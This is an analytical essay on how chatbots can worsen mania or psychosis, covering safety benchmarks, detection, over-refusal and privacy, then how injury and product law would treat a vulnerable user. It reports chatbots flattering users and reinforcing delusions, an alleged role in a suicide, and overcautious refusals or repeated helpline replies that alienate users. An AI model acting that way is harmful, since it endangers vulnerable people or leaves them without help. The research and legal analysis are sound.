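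Outside testing also found that newer models are safer. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions, including versions of Google's Gemini. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners pointing to sources of help, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the models alone, whereas Anthropic's own tests found a large benefit from its app's instructions. The two tests used different conversations and graders, so both findings could be correct, but a company's score on its own test should not settle the question.

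### What identical scripts can prove

As with DelusionEval, when models reply differently to the same messages and testers repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance, the difference must come from the models or their instructions. The better result also shows that a safer reply was technically possible at the time, which matters in product law and undermines any company's claim that its chatbot's replies to a sick user were unavoidable.

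The same evidence is a poor guide to how many people a chatbot has harmed. Transluce deliberately included difficult edge cases among its 157 simulated users, so its 36% figure is not the risk to a typical user, or even to a typical user with psychosis. A bad score also doesn't show that the chatbot caused a particular person's illness. Ruth's chatbot could have failed every test and still given her harmless replies that spring, or given her terrible replies that had no effect on her illness.

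To measure the harm a chatbot's replies cause, researchers need to know how real patients react to them, and simulated patients are a poor guide. A model playing Ruth can't lose sleep, stop taking medication or phone a friend. Moore and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using no real conversations between users and chatbots, so they built theirs from chat logs. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) identifies another gap, the early phase before acute psychosis, when treatment can substantially reduce the chance that a person becomes psychotic. It follows simulated users as their condition develops and examines whether models recognise that they have become part of the user's delusion.

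Clinicians can at least check whether simulated patients are believable. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges they reviewed as broadly plausible or genuine. But even a plausible simulated conversation can end differently from one with a real patient.

AI graders raise a similar difficulty. In that study, the correlation was 0.49 between the grader's scores and individual clinicians' ratings, but only 0.41 between clinicians. The grader therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as another clinician would, which isn't very reassuring when clinicians disagree this much. Aquilina and colleagues found much better agreement on narrower judgements, such as whether a reply directed the user to help.

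Changing the AI models that run a test can also change the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.02 out of 10 when Anthropic models played the user and graded the replies, and 1.9 when an OpenAI model did both. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that Claude would still rank first, because the next best chatbot scored 3.02. But that chatbot's score came from the Anthropic graders, so the comparison is not quite fair. In general, a large gap between models is more trustworthy than any single score.

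### False alarms, refusals and privacy

A company might try to protect vulnerable users by detecting them, but when such users are rare, many of the alarms will be false, as the example based on OpenAI's figures showed. Real detectors can also be much less accurate than the one in that example. When Aquilina and colleagues tested language models as delusion detectors, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was distressed but not delusional, and OLMo missed 80% of the turns that did contain delusions.

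The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. A gentle question does little harm. A refusal, or a helpline number in reply after reply, may convince a lonely person that nobody will listen, and some of these people use the chatbot because they can't get other care. Many benchmarks don't measure this harm. For example, psychosis-bench gives a model full marks for safety interventions if it recommends professional help at every scored turn, even if the user would find the repetition tiresome.

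Companies test whether their models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, alongside clearly risky and ambiguous ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and adds fewer judgemental caveats. But a reply can be cold without being a refusal. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of users' feelings, although human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

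A better test would include vulnerable users who need ordinary help. Ruth might ask how to tell a new employer about her bipolar disorder, and the chatbot should give her good advice. The amplification measure can detect a failure to do so if it compares the tested chatbot with a supportive one. The score is positive if a user ends up feeling worse than they would have after a helpful answer, even if the tested chatbot never confirmed a delusion.

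Detection can also reduce users' privacy. To notice that Ruth is becoming manic, a company may have to compare her conversations over several weeks, and in effect hold a psychiatric record that she never agreed to. OpenAI's card describes a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, staff review the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and may contact the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. People who fear being reported may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, so that neither the chatbot nor anyone else can respond to them.

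Some protections work without identifying vulnerable users. A chatbot that doesn't flatter business plans is safer for Ruth and probably more useful to everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues tested both general and user-specific protections in the four weaker models. A fixed safety instruction, the same for every user, increased offers of help but did not significantly reduce the confirmation of delusions. Confirmation fell significantly only when the model assessed whether the user was delusional and then planned its reply accordingly. That assessment needs only the current conversation, so a company could use it without keeping a record. Companies should probably begin with protections for everyone and reserve tracking across conversations for dangers these can't address.

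### Monitoring after release

Tests before release mostly use short conversations and simulated people, so companies also need to learn what happens in real use. OpenAI distinguishes its worst-case tests from measurements taken after release, which can show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour changes. But a count of troubled conversations doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse, as the figures for psychosis and mania illustrated.

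Gradual releases could help answer that question. If a company gives a new version to a random half of its users for a month, the other half serve as a comparison group at almost no extra cost. Volunteers with bipolar disorder in both halves could report on their health. The company should count the people who receive bad replies as well as the replies themselves, because 1,000 bad replies spread over 1,000 users could do much less damage than the same number sent to ten.

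The results would also show whether the simulated tests predict harm to real users. If volunteers have more manic episodes after using the models that do worst with simulated manic users, developers can put more trust in the tests. If a large enough study finds no such relationship, a good score on a system card is weak evidence of safety. Severe episodes are rare, so even large companies might have to pool their data to detect a relationship, and outside researchers would need access to the results before anyone else could rely on them.

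## How injury law treats people who are unusually easy to harm

If Ruth sued the company behind her chatbot, safety tests and monitoring data could support her case, but a court would also have to decide what difference her bipolar disorder makes. In a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused her injury. The injury must also not be too remote, which roughly means too hard to foresee. The court would decide how much the company owes only after these requirements were met.

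Ruth's vulnerability can help or hurt her case at every stage, and much depends on whether the company knew about it. In one version of the story, she never mentions her illness, and nothing she types clearly reveals it. In another, she tells the chatbot in the first week that she has bipolar disorder and that losing sleep can make her manic.

### Duty and breach

Courts have long held that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who use their products, so this duty is often easy to establish when a product causes a physical injury. The duty is less certain when the product is conversation and the injury is purely mental.

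A known vulnerability can change what counts as reasonable care. In Paris v Stepney Borough Council (1951), a garage worker who was already blind in one eye lost the other when a chip of metal flew into it. His employer knew about the blind eye but had not given him goggles. As the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, losing the sight of one eye is significantly worse for a one-eyed man, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the employer should have considered this. An employer could therefore be careless towards him without being careless towards colleagues doing the same job.

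Ruth can make the same argument if she disclosed her illness. Praising a business plan at three in the morning may be harmless for most users but careless towards someone who has just explained what lost sleep does to her. The company might reply that only its software received the message and no employee read it. It is not settled whether the company would then count as knowing about her illness in the legal sense.

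If Ruth never mentioned her illness, the company could not have known she was ill. But OpenAI's estimates show that a company can know roughly how many of its users seem manic or psychotic. Ruth could argue that reasonable care for such a large group required protections that work for everyone, such as less flattery. Her case would be weaker if only a safeguard designed for bipolar users would have helped.

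### Proving the cause

California courts use the substantial factor test. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction, jurors ask whether a reasonable person would say that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but the conduct need not be the only cause. The notes to the instruction quote a ruling that even "a very minor force" qualifies if it does cause harm. The company therefore gains little by proving that Ruth's illness contributed far more than its chatbot did. A companion instruction, No. 431 (Judicial Council of California, 2026), prevents a negligent defendant from escaping responsibility because some other "person, condition, or event", such as bipolar disorder, was also a substantial factor.

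In most cases the but-for test still applies, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and the company presented evidence that the crash would have broken them anyway. The California Supreme Court held that General Motors was entitled to a specific jury instruction on that point. A chatbot company could ask for a similar instruction if it had evidence that Ruth was about to become manic anyway.

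Ruth has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Her biggest difficulty is showing that her sleep was still normal when the long sessions began. Her disclosures to the chatbot could help, because if she told it how she was sleeping, the log contains a dated record that a user who hid her illness would probably lack.

The case is harder if Ruth's father dies. Her threshold is 10. The grief alone would take her to 12, and the late nights alone would take her to 11. Either is enough, so neither is a but-for cause of the episode. When independent causes would each have been enough, California courts drop the but-for test and ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor. Otherwise, someone who carelessly started a fire could avoid paying because lightning had started another fire that would have burned down the same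 house. But if the late nights had added only 1 point, they would not have been enough without the grief. The company would not then be liable for the start of the episode, though it might be liable for making it worse.

Some harms, such as death, are indivisible, meaning that nobody can divide them among their causes. California courts have held each of several wrongdoers liable for all of an indivisible harm. But since 1986, each wrongdoer in California has generally had to pay only its own percentage of non-financial losses such as pain and suffering. Those percentages measure fault, so a court can't assign one to an illness.

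### The eggshell rule

The best-known American case on vulnerable people arose in a Wisconsin classroom. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Vosburg v. Putney*, 11-year-old George Putney reached across the aisle and lightly kicked 14-year-old Andrew Vosburg just below the knee. Putney did not know that Vosburg had injured the leg about six weeks earlier. Vosburg needed surgery to remove diseased bone and never regained full use of the leg.

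In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer is liable for all injuries resulting directly from the wrongful act, foreseeable or not, a principle called the eggshell rule. An earlier Wisconsin case, *McNamara v. Village of Clintonville*, had already allowed extra damages where an existing disease might have prolonged an injury. American courts now accept the rule everywhere. Bentley (2017), in *Presenting the “unusually susceptible” plaintiff to a jury*, quotes a legal treatise whose researchers could not find a single American case rejecting it.

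But the judges first had to find that Putney had done something wrong. They thought the kick was unlawful because the teacher had already called the class to order. If the boys had been playing in the playground and Putney had meant no harm, the judges would have hesitated to hold him liable, even with the same fragile leg and the same injury. The eggshell rule determines how much a wrongdoer owes, and it applies only after someone has proved a wrong. If Ruth's chatbot had behaved as a carefully designed chatbot should, her fragility would not make the company liable.

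The rule also doesn't remove the need to prove causation. Putney argued that the bone was already diseased and that the kick at most hastened the disease. The judges ordered a new trial because a doctor had blamed the kick in answer to a question that left out the earlier wound. An expert who blamed a chatbot for Ruth's mania without considering her medication, sleep and psychiatric history would face the same objection.

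The English case of Smith v. Leech Brain (1962) applied the rule to negligence. Smith worked beside a tank of molten metal, and a splash burned his lip. The tissue was already pre-malignant, and the burn set off a cancer that killed him. His employers had been negligent, but they argued that no one could have foreseen cancer from such a burn. A year earlier, in the Wagon Mound case, judges in London had ruled that a negligent person is liable only for foreseeable damage.

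Lord Parker resolved the conflict by distinguishing the type of injury from its extent. The employers could foresee a burn, so they were liable for whatever the burn did to this particular man. Tay (1963), in *Foreseeability and the “Egg-Shell Skull” Cases*, agrees with this reading but notes that it was unclear whether Lord Parker saw the eggshell rule as an exception to The Wagon Mound or as consistent with it.

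Ruth's claim depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the type of injury. If the type is psychiatric harm in general, her mania is only an unexpectedly severe example. If mania is its own type, she has to show that the company could have foreseen it. That is easy if she warned the chatbot about mania and harder if she did not, though published estimates like OpenAI's would help her.

### Tighter rules for purely mental harm

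Courts have been wary of claims for mental harm without physical injury, partly because an everyday mishap could otherwise expose a business to claims it could not have anticipated. They commonly restrict these claims by asking whether the conduct would foreseeably have harmed a person of ordinary fortitude, meaning someone with normal psychological resilience.

A Canadian case about bottled water illustrates the restriction. Mr. Mustapha was about to install a new bottle when he saw a dead fly and part of another inside. He became obsessed with what this meant for his family's health and developed major depression, a phobia and anxiety. In its 2008 judgement, which *Dead Fly in Culligan's Bottle of Water* (2009) reproduces at length, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the supplier, Culligan, owed him a duty and breached it, that he suffered a real injury, and that the breach in fact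 caused it. He still lost, because he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude would foreseeably have suffered a serious injury from seeing the flies.

This is consistent with the eggshell rule, because the two apply at different stages. *Mental Injuries*, from the Canadian Bar Association's British Columbia branch, explains that if it was foreseeable that a person of ordinary fortitude would suffer mental injury, the defendant must take the actual plaintiff as he is. Someone who becomes psychotic after an event that would have made most people depressed can recover for the psychosis.

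The Canadian judges also held that courts need not apply the ordinary fortitude test strictly if the defendant actually knew of the plaintiff's particular sensibilities. This exception could decide Ruth's case. Her mania may be foreseeable if she disclosed her illness to the chatbot and a court treats what she told it as something the company knew. If she did not disclose it, she must show that weeks of flattery and late nights could seriously harm an ordinary user, and there is little evidence for that.

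Klar (2008), a Canadian scholar of injury law, asked what the court would have decided if, say, 10% of people would have reacted as badly as Mr. Mustapha. The court left that unclear, and the answer matters for chatbots. In the invented figures used earlier, vulnerable people were only 5% of heavy users but had 91% of the extra episodes, so a test based on ordinary users would exclude most of the people such a product harms. That test makes sense for a water company that cannot predict which customer will be horrified by a fly, but less for a company that counts users in crisis every week.

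In Saadati v. Moorhead (2017), the same court removed another obstacle by rejecting a separate test for mental injury and no longer requiring a recognised psychiatric illness (Hawes, 2017, *Mental Injury and Negligence Law*). Claimants still have to meet the ordinary fortitude test and show that the disturbance was serious (Mondaq, *Physical and Mental Injury Equal Under the Law*). The change matters less to Ruth, who has a diagnosis, than to users who suffer serious distress without one.

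English law has an unusual exception. In the House of Lords case *Page v Smith* (1995), a teacher with long-standing chronic fatigue syndrome was recovering from a bad attack when another driver cut across his path. Nobody was physically hurt in the collision, but he said it made his condition permanent. The trial judge awarded him £162,153. The Court of Appeal reversed the award because psychiatric illness was not foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude.

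The House of Lords sided with the teacher on this point by three to two. According to The Independent's report, Lord Lloyd called him a primary victim, meaning someone directly involved in the accident and within range of foreseeable physical injury. Because physical injury was foreseeable, the teacher did not have to show that mental injury was too. Lord Keith dissented, seeing no logical reason to treat people in an accident differently from people who witness one. Australian courts have since rejected the majority's approach.

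The exception would probably not help Ruth, since a conversation about a business idea carries no obvious risk of physical injury. It might help a user whose chatbot encouraged self-harm, because physical injury is then foreseeable. *Psychiatric injury in breach of a relationship* (Handford, 2018) proposes treating cases differently when the claimant and defendant already had a relationship. A company whose product has talked to Ruth every night for five weeks might fit that description better than a passing driver would, but Handford's proposal is not established law.

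Some American courts have been more willing to compensate for mental illness after a minor accident. In the Second Circuit's *Steinhauser v. the Hertz Corporation* (1970), the plaintiff was 14 when a car crossed into her family's lane and hit their car. She had no bodily injury, but her mental state deteriorated quickly and doctors diagnosed schizophrenia. According to H2O's *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp*, she had a predisposition to the illness, and expert evidence suggested that the crash was a "precipitating factor" but not the only cause. The appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider whether the crash had triggered a latent illness. A defendant can therefore be liable for triggering an illness even when the diathesis came first.

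Knowledge of a vulnerability can also support a different claim, for intentionally or recklessly causing severe distress through outrageous conduct. The judges in *Bialik v. E.I. DuPont de Mours and Co* compared ordering someone terrified of heights to climb a tall ladder with giving the same order to a young athlete, who might enjoy it. A California court, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, said conduct may become "heartless" when a person continues despite knowing of another's susceptibility. Ruth would need evidence about what people at the company knew and chose to do, and a few bad replies from its software would probably not be enough.

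### Existing illness and new damage

If Ruth gets through all these stages, the jury has to decide the amount of her damages. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3927. Aggravation of Preexisting Condition or Disability* (2025) sets out the aggravation rule. Ruth can't recover for any physical or emotional condition she had before the company's conduct, but if the company's wrongful conduct made such a condition worse, the jury must compensate her for the effect on it.

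Under the eggshell rule in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025), jurors must award full compensation for the damage the wrongful conduct caused, "even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury". Both instructions apply only to wrongful conduct, so neither helps Ruth if the company did nothing wrong.

The instructions are compatible because they cover different questions. The aggravation rule sets the starting point, which is Ruth's actual health before she used the chatbot, not an average person's. The eggshell rule then prevents the jury from reducing the award because her health fell further than an average person's would have. She was already paying for medication and appointments, so the company does not owe her for those. It does owe her for the hospital stay, even though her friend could have kept the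 same hours and stayed well. Disclosure does not change either calculation, although it may determine whether her case reaches the question of damages.

A California appeals court warned in 1977 that it is "by no means self-evident" that setting off a flare-up counts as causing an injury, so general jury instructions on causation may not be enough. Bentley, a lawyer who represents injured people, describes using both instructions in the case of a woman with a traumatic childhood who was scarred in an explosion. Both sides' experts agreed that her history made her more susceptible to psychological injury. Under the eggshell rule, that history explains why the explosion hurt her so badly, though a defence lawyer might hope to blame the history instead.

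### Harm that was coming anyway

Canadian lawyers call a person with a stable weakness a "thin skull" and a person whose condition was already likely to get worse a "crumbling skull". *How Canadian Courts Have Turned “Thin Skull” Damages into “Crumbling Skull” Damages* (Bogoroch and Chandler, 2002) discusses the leading case, Athey v. Leonati (1996), in detail. Mr. Athey had had back problems since 1972. He was in two car accidents in early 1991, then herniated a disc while stretching. The trial judge found the accidents 25% responsible and awarded him 25% of his damages.

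The Supreme Court of Canada awarded him full damages. Because the accidents had materially contributed to the herniation, the court refused to reduce the award to account for his bad back. A reduction would have left him worse off than if nobody had been negligent. The same reasoning rules out reducing Ruth's damages on the ground that her bipolar disorder helped cause her mania.

The court also set a limit, the crumbling skull rule. A defendant has to restore the plaintiff's original position, including its risks, but not a better one. If there was a "measurable risk" that an existing condition would have harmed the plaintiff anyway, the court can reduce the award. That reduction did not apply to Mr. Athey, but it could well apply to someone with recurring episodes of mania. The mere possibility of another episode should not be enough, so the company would need evidence such as Ruth's past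 rate of relapse or signs that she was already becoming unwell.

Courts use different standards of proof for what happened and for what would have happened later. In the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), one judge gave the example of an injured hand, where a court has to estimate the chance that arthritis would have developed even without the accident. If Ruth proves that the chatbot probably triggered her episode, the court treats this as a fact, even if it is only 60% likely. But if she had a 20% chance of an equally bad episode that year anyway, the court could reduce her compensation for that year's losses by 20%.

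Some judges use a period of time instead of a percentage. In *Smithurst v Sealant Construction Services Ltd*, an English trial judge found that a man with a back injury would probably have suffered a similar one within two years anyway, and assessed his damages on that basis. If Ruth was certain to have an episode and the chatbot made it happen six months earlier, a court taking this approach would compensate her mainly for the six months of health she lost.

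Canadian judges have not applied Athey consistently either. In a case about a defective sledgehammer, a judge found that the plaintiff's shoulder problems had been inevitable and that the accident had only hastened them. The judge still made the defendants pay for his full losses, which is hard to reconcile with the crumbling skull rule.

### Illness is not fault

Comparative fault reduces an award when the injured person's own conduct was also careless. An illness such as bipolar disorder is not conduct, so it can't count as fault, however much it contributed to the harm. Insurance Age's *Shared blame for an untimely death* reports the English case of Reginald Badger, a boilermaker who had worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer at 63. The court cut his family's damages by 20% because he had failed to give up smoking, but inherited weak lungs would not have been grounds for a reduction.

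Ruth's choices are harder to assess, because she was free to go to bed in the first week but much less so by the fourth. Courts differ on whether to hold a mentally ill plaintiff to the standard of a healthy person. If the chatbot helped take away her judgement, it would be odd to blame her for lacking it. The company might call her careless for using the product all night without mentioning a serious illness, but it can't say that if she did mention it and the chatbot kept encouraging her.

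The table applies the rules in order to an invented claim, assuming that Ruth has already proved the company liable.

| Step | Change | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| All her losses and treatment costs in the year after the episode | | $105,000 |
| Aggravation rule: she already needed $5,000 of treatment a year | −$5,000 | $100,000 |
| Eggshell rule: a sturdier user would have stayed well | None | $100,000 |
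| Crumbling skull rule: 20% chance of an equally bad episode that year anyway | −$20,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative fault: Ruth was 10% at fault | −$8,000 | $72,000 |

If the company also persuaded the jury to halve the award because bipolar disorder was "half the cause", Ruth would receive $36,000. The Canadian court rejected this kind of division in Athey. It would also count her illness twice, since the award already reflects the treatment she needed and the risk she faced.

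### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between someone's earlier negligence and the death, making it a "superseding cause". California's general test for later misconduct by another person, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), includes whether a reasonable person would find that conduct highly unusual. The test was not written for suicide, but it shows why courts care how predictable a later act was.

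The main exception applies when the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to control what they did. A California appeals court recognised this in Tate v. Canonica (1960). It also held that someone who intentionally causes severe mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim was still able to choose. In England, the House of Lords went further in Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008). A worker became severely depressed after a factory accident and killed himself almost six years later. His employer was liable for the death because the depression the accident caused had impaired his capacity to make a reasoned decision about his life.

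Another exception applies to people who have taken on responsibility for someone's safety, such as hospital staff and jailers. Preventing suicide can be part of their duty, so a suicide does not automatically excuse them. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court declined to extend this duty to church counsellors who were not therapists. A chatbot company could argue that it has even less responsibility than a pastor who meets someone in person. But the claim in Nally was mainly that the counsellors had failed to prevent a death, and a company whose product encouraged a user's suicide would have a weaker defence.

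Suppose Ruth's mania had given way to severe depression and she had died by suicide. If she had never disclosed her illness, her family would have to rely mainly on the exception for illness, by showing that the chatbot, by contributing to the episode, left her unable to control her actions. Her earlier diagnosis would not defeat that argument, because worsening an illness is also an injury. If she had told the chatbot about her illness and later about her suicidal thoughts, her family could also argue that the danger was foreseeable and that the company should have designed the chatbot to respond safely.

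A death also changes how the aggravation rule applies. The notes to California's instruction on existing conditions cite a 1980 ruling that the instruction is proper only when the injured person claims compensation, not in a wrongful death claim. Ruth's family would be claiming for their own loss, and her death was an entirely new harm that came after she used the chatbot. Her illness could still reduce the award if it had shortened her life expectancy.

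## What product law requires for sensitive users

Ruth could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Her claim would concern design and warnings, since the chatbot presumably worked as the company designed it to. The eggshell rule affects only what the company owes once she has proved a defect. To prove one, she has to show that companies must consider users like her when they design a product and decide what to warn about. The closest precedents on that question concern allergies.

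### The allergy rule

David Livingston, who had asthma, asked a waitress in a California restaurant whether the vegetable soup contained the flavouring monosodium glutamate. According to his complaint, she said it did not. The soup did contain it, and he alleged that the reaction stopped his breathing and his heart and left him with brain damage. The trial judge struck out his strict liability claim because there was "nothing wrong with the soup", and a jury found that the restaurant had not been negligent. The California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial on the failure to warn (*Livingston v. Marie Callenders, Inc*, 1999).

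The Restatements are summaries of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, section 2, comment k, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers would not generally know of the danger or expect to find the ingredient in the product. The seller need not warn about common allergens, such as eggs, because people who are allergic to them already know to avoid them.

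Livingston's claim could survive the jury's verdict because California law distinguishes strict liability for a missing warning from negligence. Under strict liability, sensible reasons for not warning are no defence if the risk was known or knowable from the scientific knowledge of the time.

The American Law Institute wrote the rule for ingredients, so it applies to a chatbot's flattery only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. Many people with bipolar disorder know that losing sleep is dangerous for them, but far fewer would expect a chatbot to praise a bad idea every night for five weeks.

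### What counts as a substantial number

Linda Green, a hospital technologist in Wisconsin, developed a severe latex allergy from the gloves she wore at work. Her experts estimated that 5% to 17% of health care workers were sensitive to latex. The manufacturer argued that a product most people can use safely is not defective, and that the "defect" was in Green. In *2001 WI 109* (2001), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the verdict for her. The court explained that people with extremely rare reactions usually lose because they can't show that the product is more dangerous than consumers expect, not because the defect is in them.

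The judges compared her case with others from around the country.

| Product | How common the reaction was | Enough for liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Latex gloves | 5–17% of health care workers | Yes |
| Isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals | 5–7% of people exposed | Yes, or at least enough for a jury to consider |
| Raw oysters containing bacteria | 0.6–1.9 per 100,000 people | No |
| Hair relaxer | 4 complaints in 7 million applications | No |
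| Fingernail glue | 1 report in over 1 million products sold | No |
| Shampoo | 3 reports in 225 million products sold | No |

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 70 per 100,000, which falls in the wide gap between the rates for the oysters and the industrial chemicals. In a service with a billion weekly users, it would be 700,000 people. The Wisconsin judges noted that latex allergy could affect between 377,550 and 1,283,670 American health care workers. The chatbot figure is within that range, even though its percentage is about a seventieth of the lowest estimate for gloves.

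If the duty to warn depended only on the number of such people, a small rival with a million users and the same rate would have 700 and might owe them no warning, although each would be in the same danger. Comment k provides a better approach because it sets no minimum percentage and allows a court to accept a smaller number of susceptible people when the harm is more severe. Psychosis, mania and suicide are severe, and a warning costs a software company very little, so a fraction of 1% should probably be enough to require one.

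The analogy is weaker on causation than on the percentage. Green's experts had good evidence that latex proteins cause latex allergy, but OpenAI's figure counts crises from any cause, so Ruth would still need evidence that chatbots can set off or worsen mania. The rule also covers all susceptible people, including those who are currently well, so 0.07% could be much too low or much too high.

In the shampoo case, *Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company*, the judge suggested that a manufacturer need not change a formula that is safe for nearly everyone, but may have to warn the few people it knows can't use it safely. That makes sense for shampoo because every customer gets the same formula. But a chatbot can respond differently to each user, so a company may be able to protect vulnerable users without changing much for everyone else.

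### Risk, utility and a safer design

California has two tests for a defective design. The lawyer Peters explains in *Products-liability jury instructions* (2013) that under the consumer expectations test, jurors ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually prefer this test because it is simpler. Under the other test, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

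Ruth might not be able to use the simpler consumer expectations test. In *Morson v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Court of Appeal rejected it for latex gloves in health care, although Wisconsin's judges decided Green's case entirely on consumer expectations the same year. An unusual psychiatric reaction to a chatbot seems at least as far from everyday experience as a latex allergy.

Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, consumer expectations remain an important factor but are no longer a separate test. The plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative unless the product is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it. That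 exception plainly does not apply to a general chatbot.

Green's jury heard good evidence of a safer alternative, although Wisconsin did not require such evidence at the time. It came from a study in which 75% of latex-sensitive people reacted to high-protein gloves but only 7% reacted to low-protein ones. Tests that give several chatbots the same script can provide similar evidence if the safer model or technique was available when the company released its product. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI could have ended conversations about self-harm and referred users to real crisis support, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A court has yet to decide whether those alternatives were feasible or would have saved him.

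The invented figures from earlier can show how the weighing works. A million people use a chatbot heavily, and 50,000 of them are vulnerable. A safer design would lower the vulnerable users' risk from 300 to 150 episodes per 10,000 a year, preventing 750 episodes annually. If each episode costs $105,000, as Ruth's did in the last section, the safer design saves about $79 million. Suppose it costs $10 million to build and makes the product worth $20 less to each user. The total cost is $30 million, well below the savings, so the old design is hard to defend. If the change made the chatbot so tiresome that each user lost $100 of value, the total cost would be $110 million, and the company would have the better argument.

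This method adds up the harm to all foreseeable users, so harm to the vulnerable 5% counts in full. However, few juries calculate this way, money is a poor measure of psychosis, and some courts may still apply the ordinary fortitude test when a product causes purely mental harm. The calculation must also include any harm the alternative does, such as leaving a suicidal person with no one to talk to when the chatbot ends the conversation.

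### Terms of use and foreseeable misuse

Companies must design products for how people will actually use them, even when that differs from the intended use. The Wisconsin judges noted that collisions are a "foreseeable use" of cars, so manufacturers must consider them. Warnings must also cover foreseeable misuse, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin (2025).

Foreseeability depends on what a company could expect people to do, and banning something doesn't make them less likely to do it. If a chatbot's terms of use forbid talk of self-harm and a user talks about it anyway, the conversation can still be foreseeable, though the company might call it misuse, as OpenAI has in litigation. If anything, the ban suggests that the company foresaw such conversations. OpenAI also tests its models on them and has published an estimate of how common they are.

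In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. The company has a better argument when a user spends hours defeating a safeguard than when a user types a despairing message. Even then, the misuse may be foreseeable, because companies know that people try to get around safeguards, for example by claiming to be writing fiction. Terms of use might still matter when a jury decides whether the user was partly at fault, but under the Third Restatement a seller can't use contract terms to avoid liability for injuries from a defective new product.

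Ruth did not misuse anything. She asked for help with a business plan, which is what companies advertise chatbots for.

### When a warning is not enough

A company would usually rather add a warning than redesign its product. The Wisconsin judges noted that adequate warnings can make many otherwise defective products safe. Under the stricter Third Restatement, a company that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

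Warnings work well for allergies because an allergy doesn't affect a person's ability to read and act on them. A nurse who knows she is allergic to latex can read the box and choose other gloves. Warnings can be less effective during mania because it affects judgement. In the first week, a notice that long sessions at night can be dangerous for people with bipolar disorder might have persuaded Ruth to set a time limit or tell her sister what to look out for. By the fourth week, she might have dismissed the same notice as meant for less gifted people. Ms. A became delusional despite the chatbot's own cautions, and knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect even the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

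To win a claim over a missing warning, Ruth has to show that she would have acted on the warning. Evidence that her judgement was too impaired for her to heed a warning weakens that claim but strengthens her design claim, because it shows that only a safer chatbot could have protected her. Shamblin's parents make both claims, alleging that the design was unsafe and that warnings about psychological dependency would have made him more sceptical and led him to seek help.

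A warning is therefore probably enough when people can read it while they are well, recognise that it applies to them and easily avoid the danger. If the product can impair the judgement people need to follow the warning, or if many of its users are already impaired, the company has to change the design. Some design changes also serve as warnings, such as making a chatbot stop praising Ruth's plan at two in the morning and remind her what she said about sleep.

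Companies may also have to warn people after a sale. As the law firm Reed Smith (1998) explains, this duty arises under the Third Restatement when a manufacturer knows of a substantial risk and can identify the people affected, and when the danger justifies the burden of warning them. A chatbot company can message every account holder, whereas a shampoo company rarely knows who bought a bottle.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

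These rules all assume that a chatbot is a product, which many defendants deny. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service.

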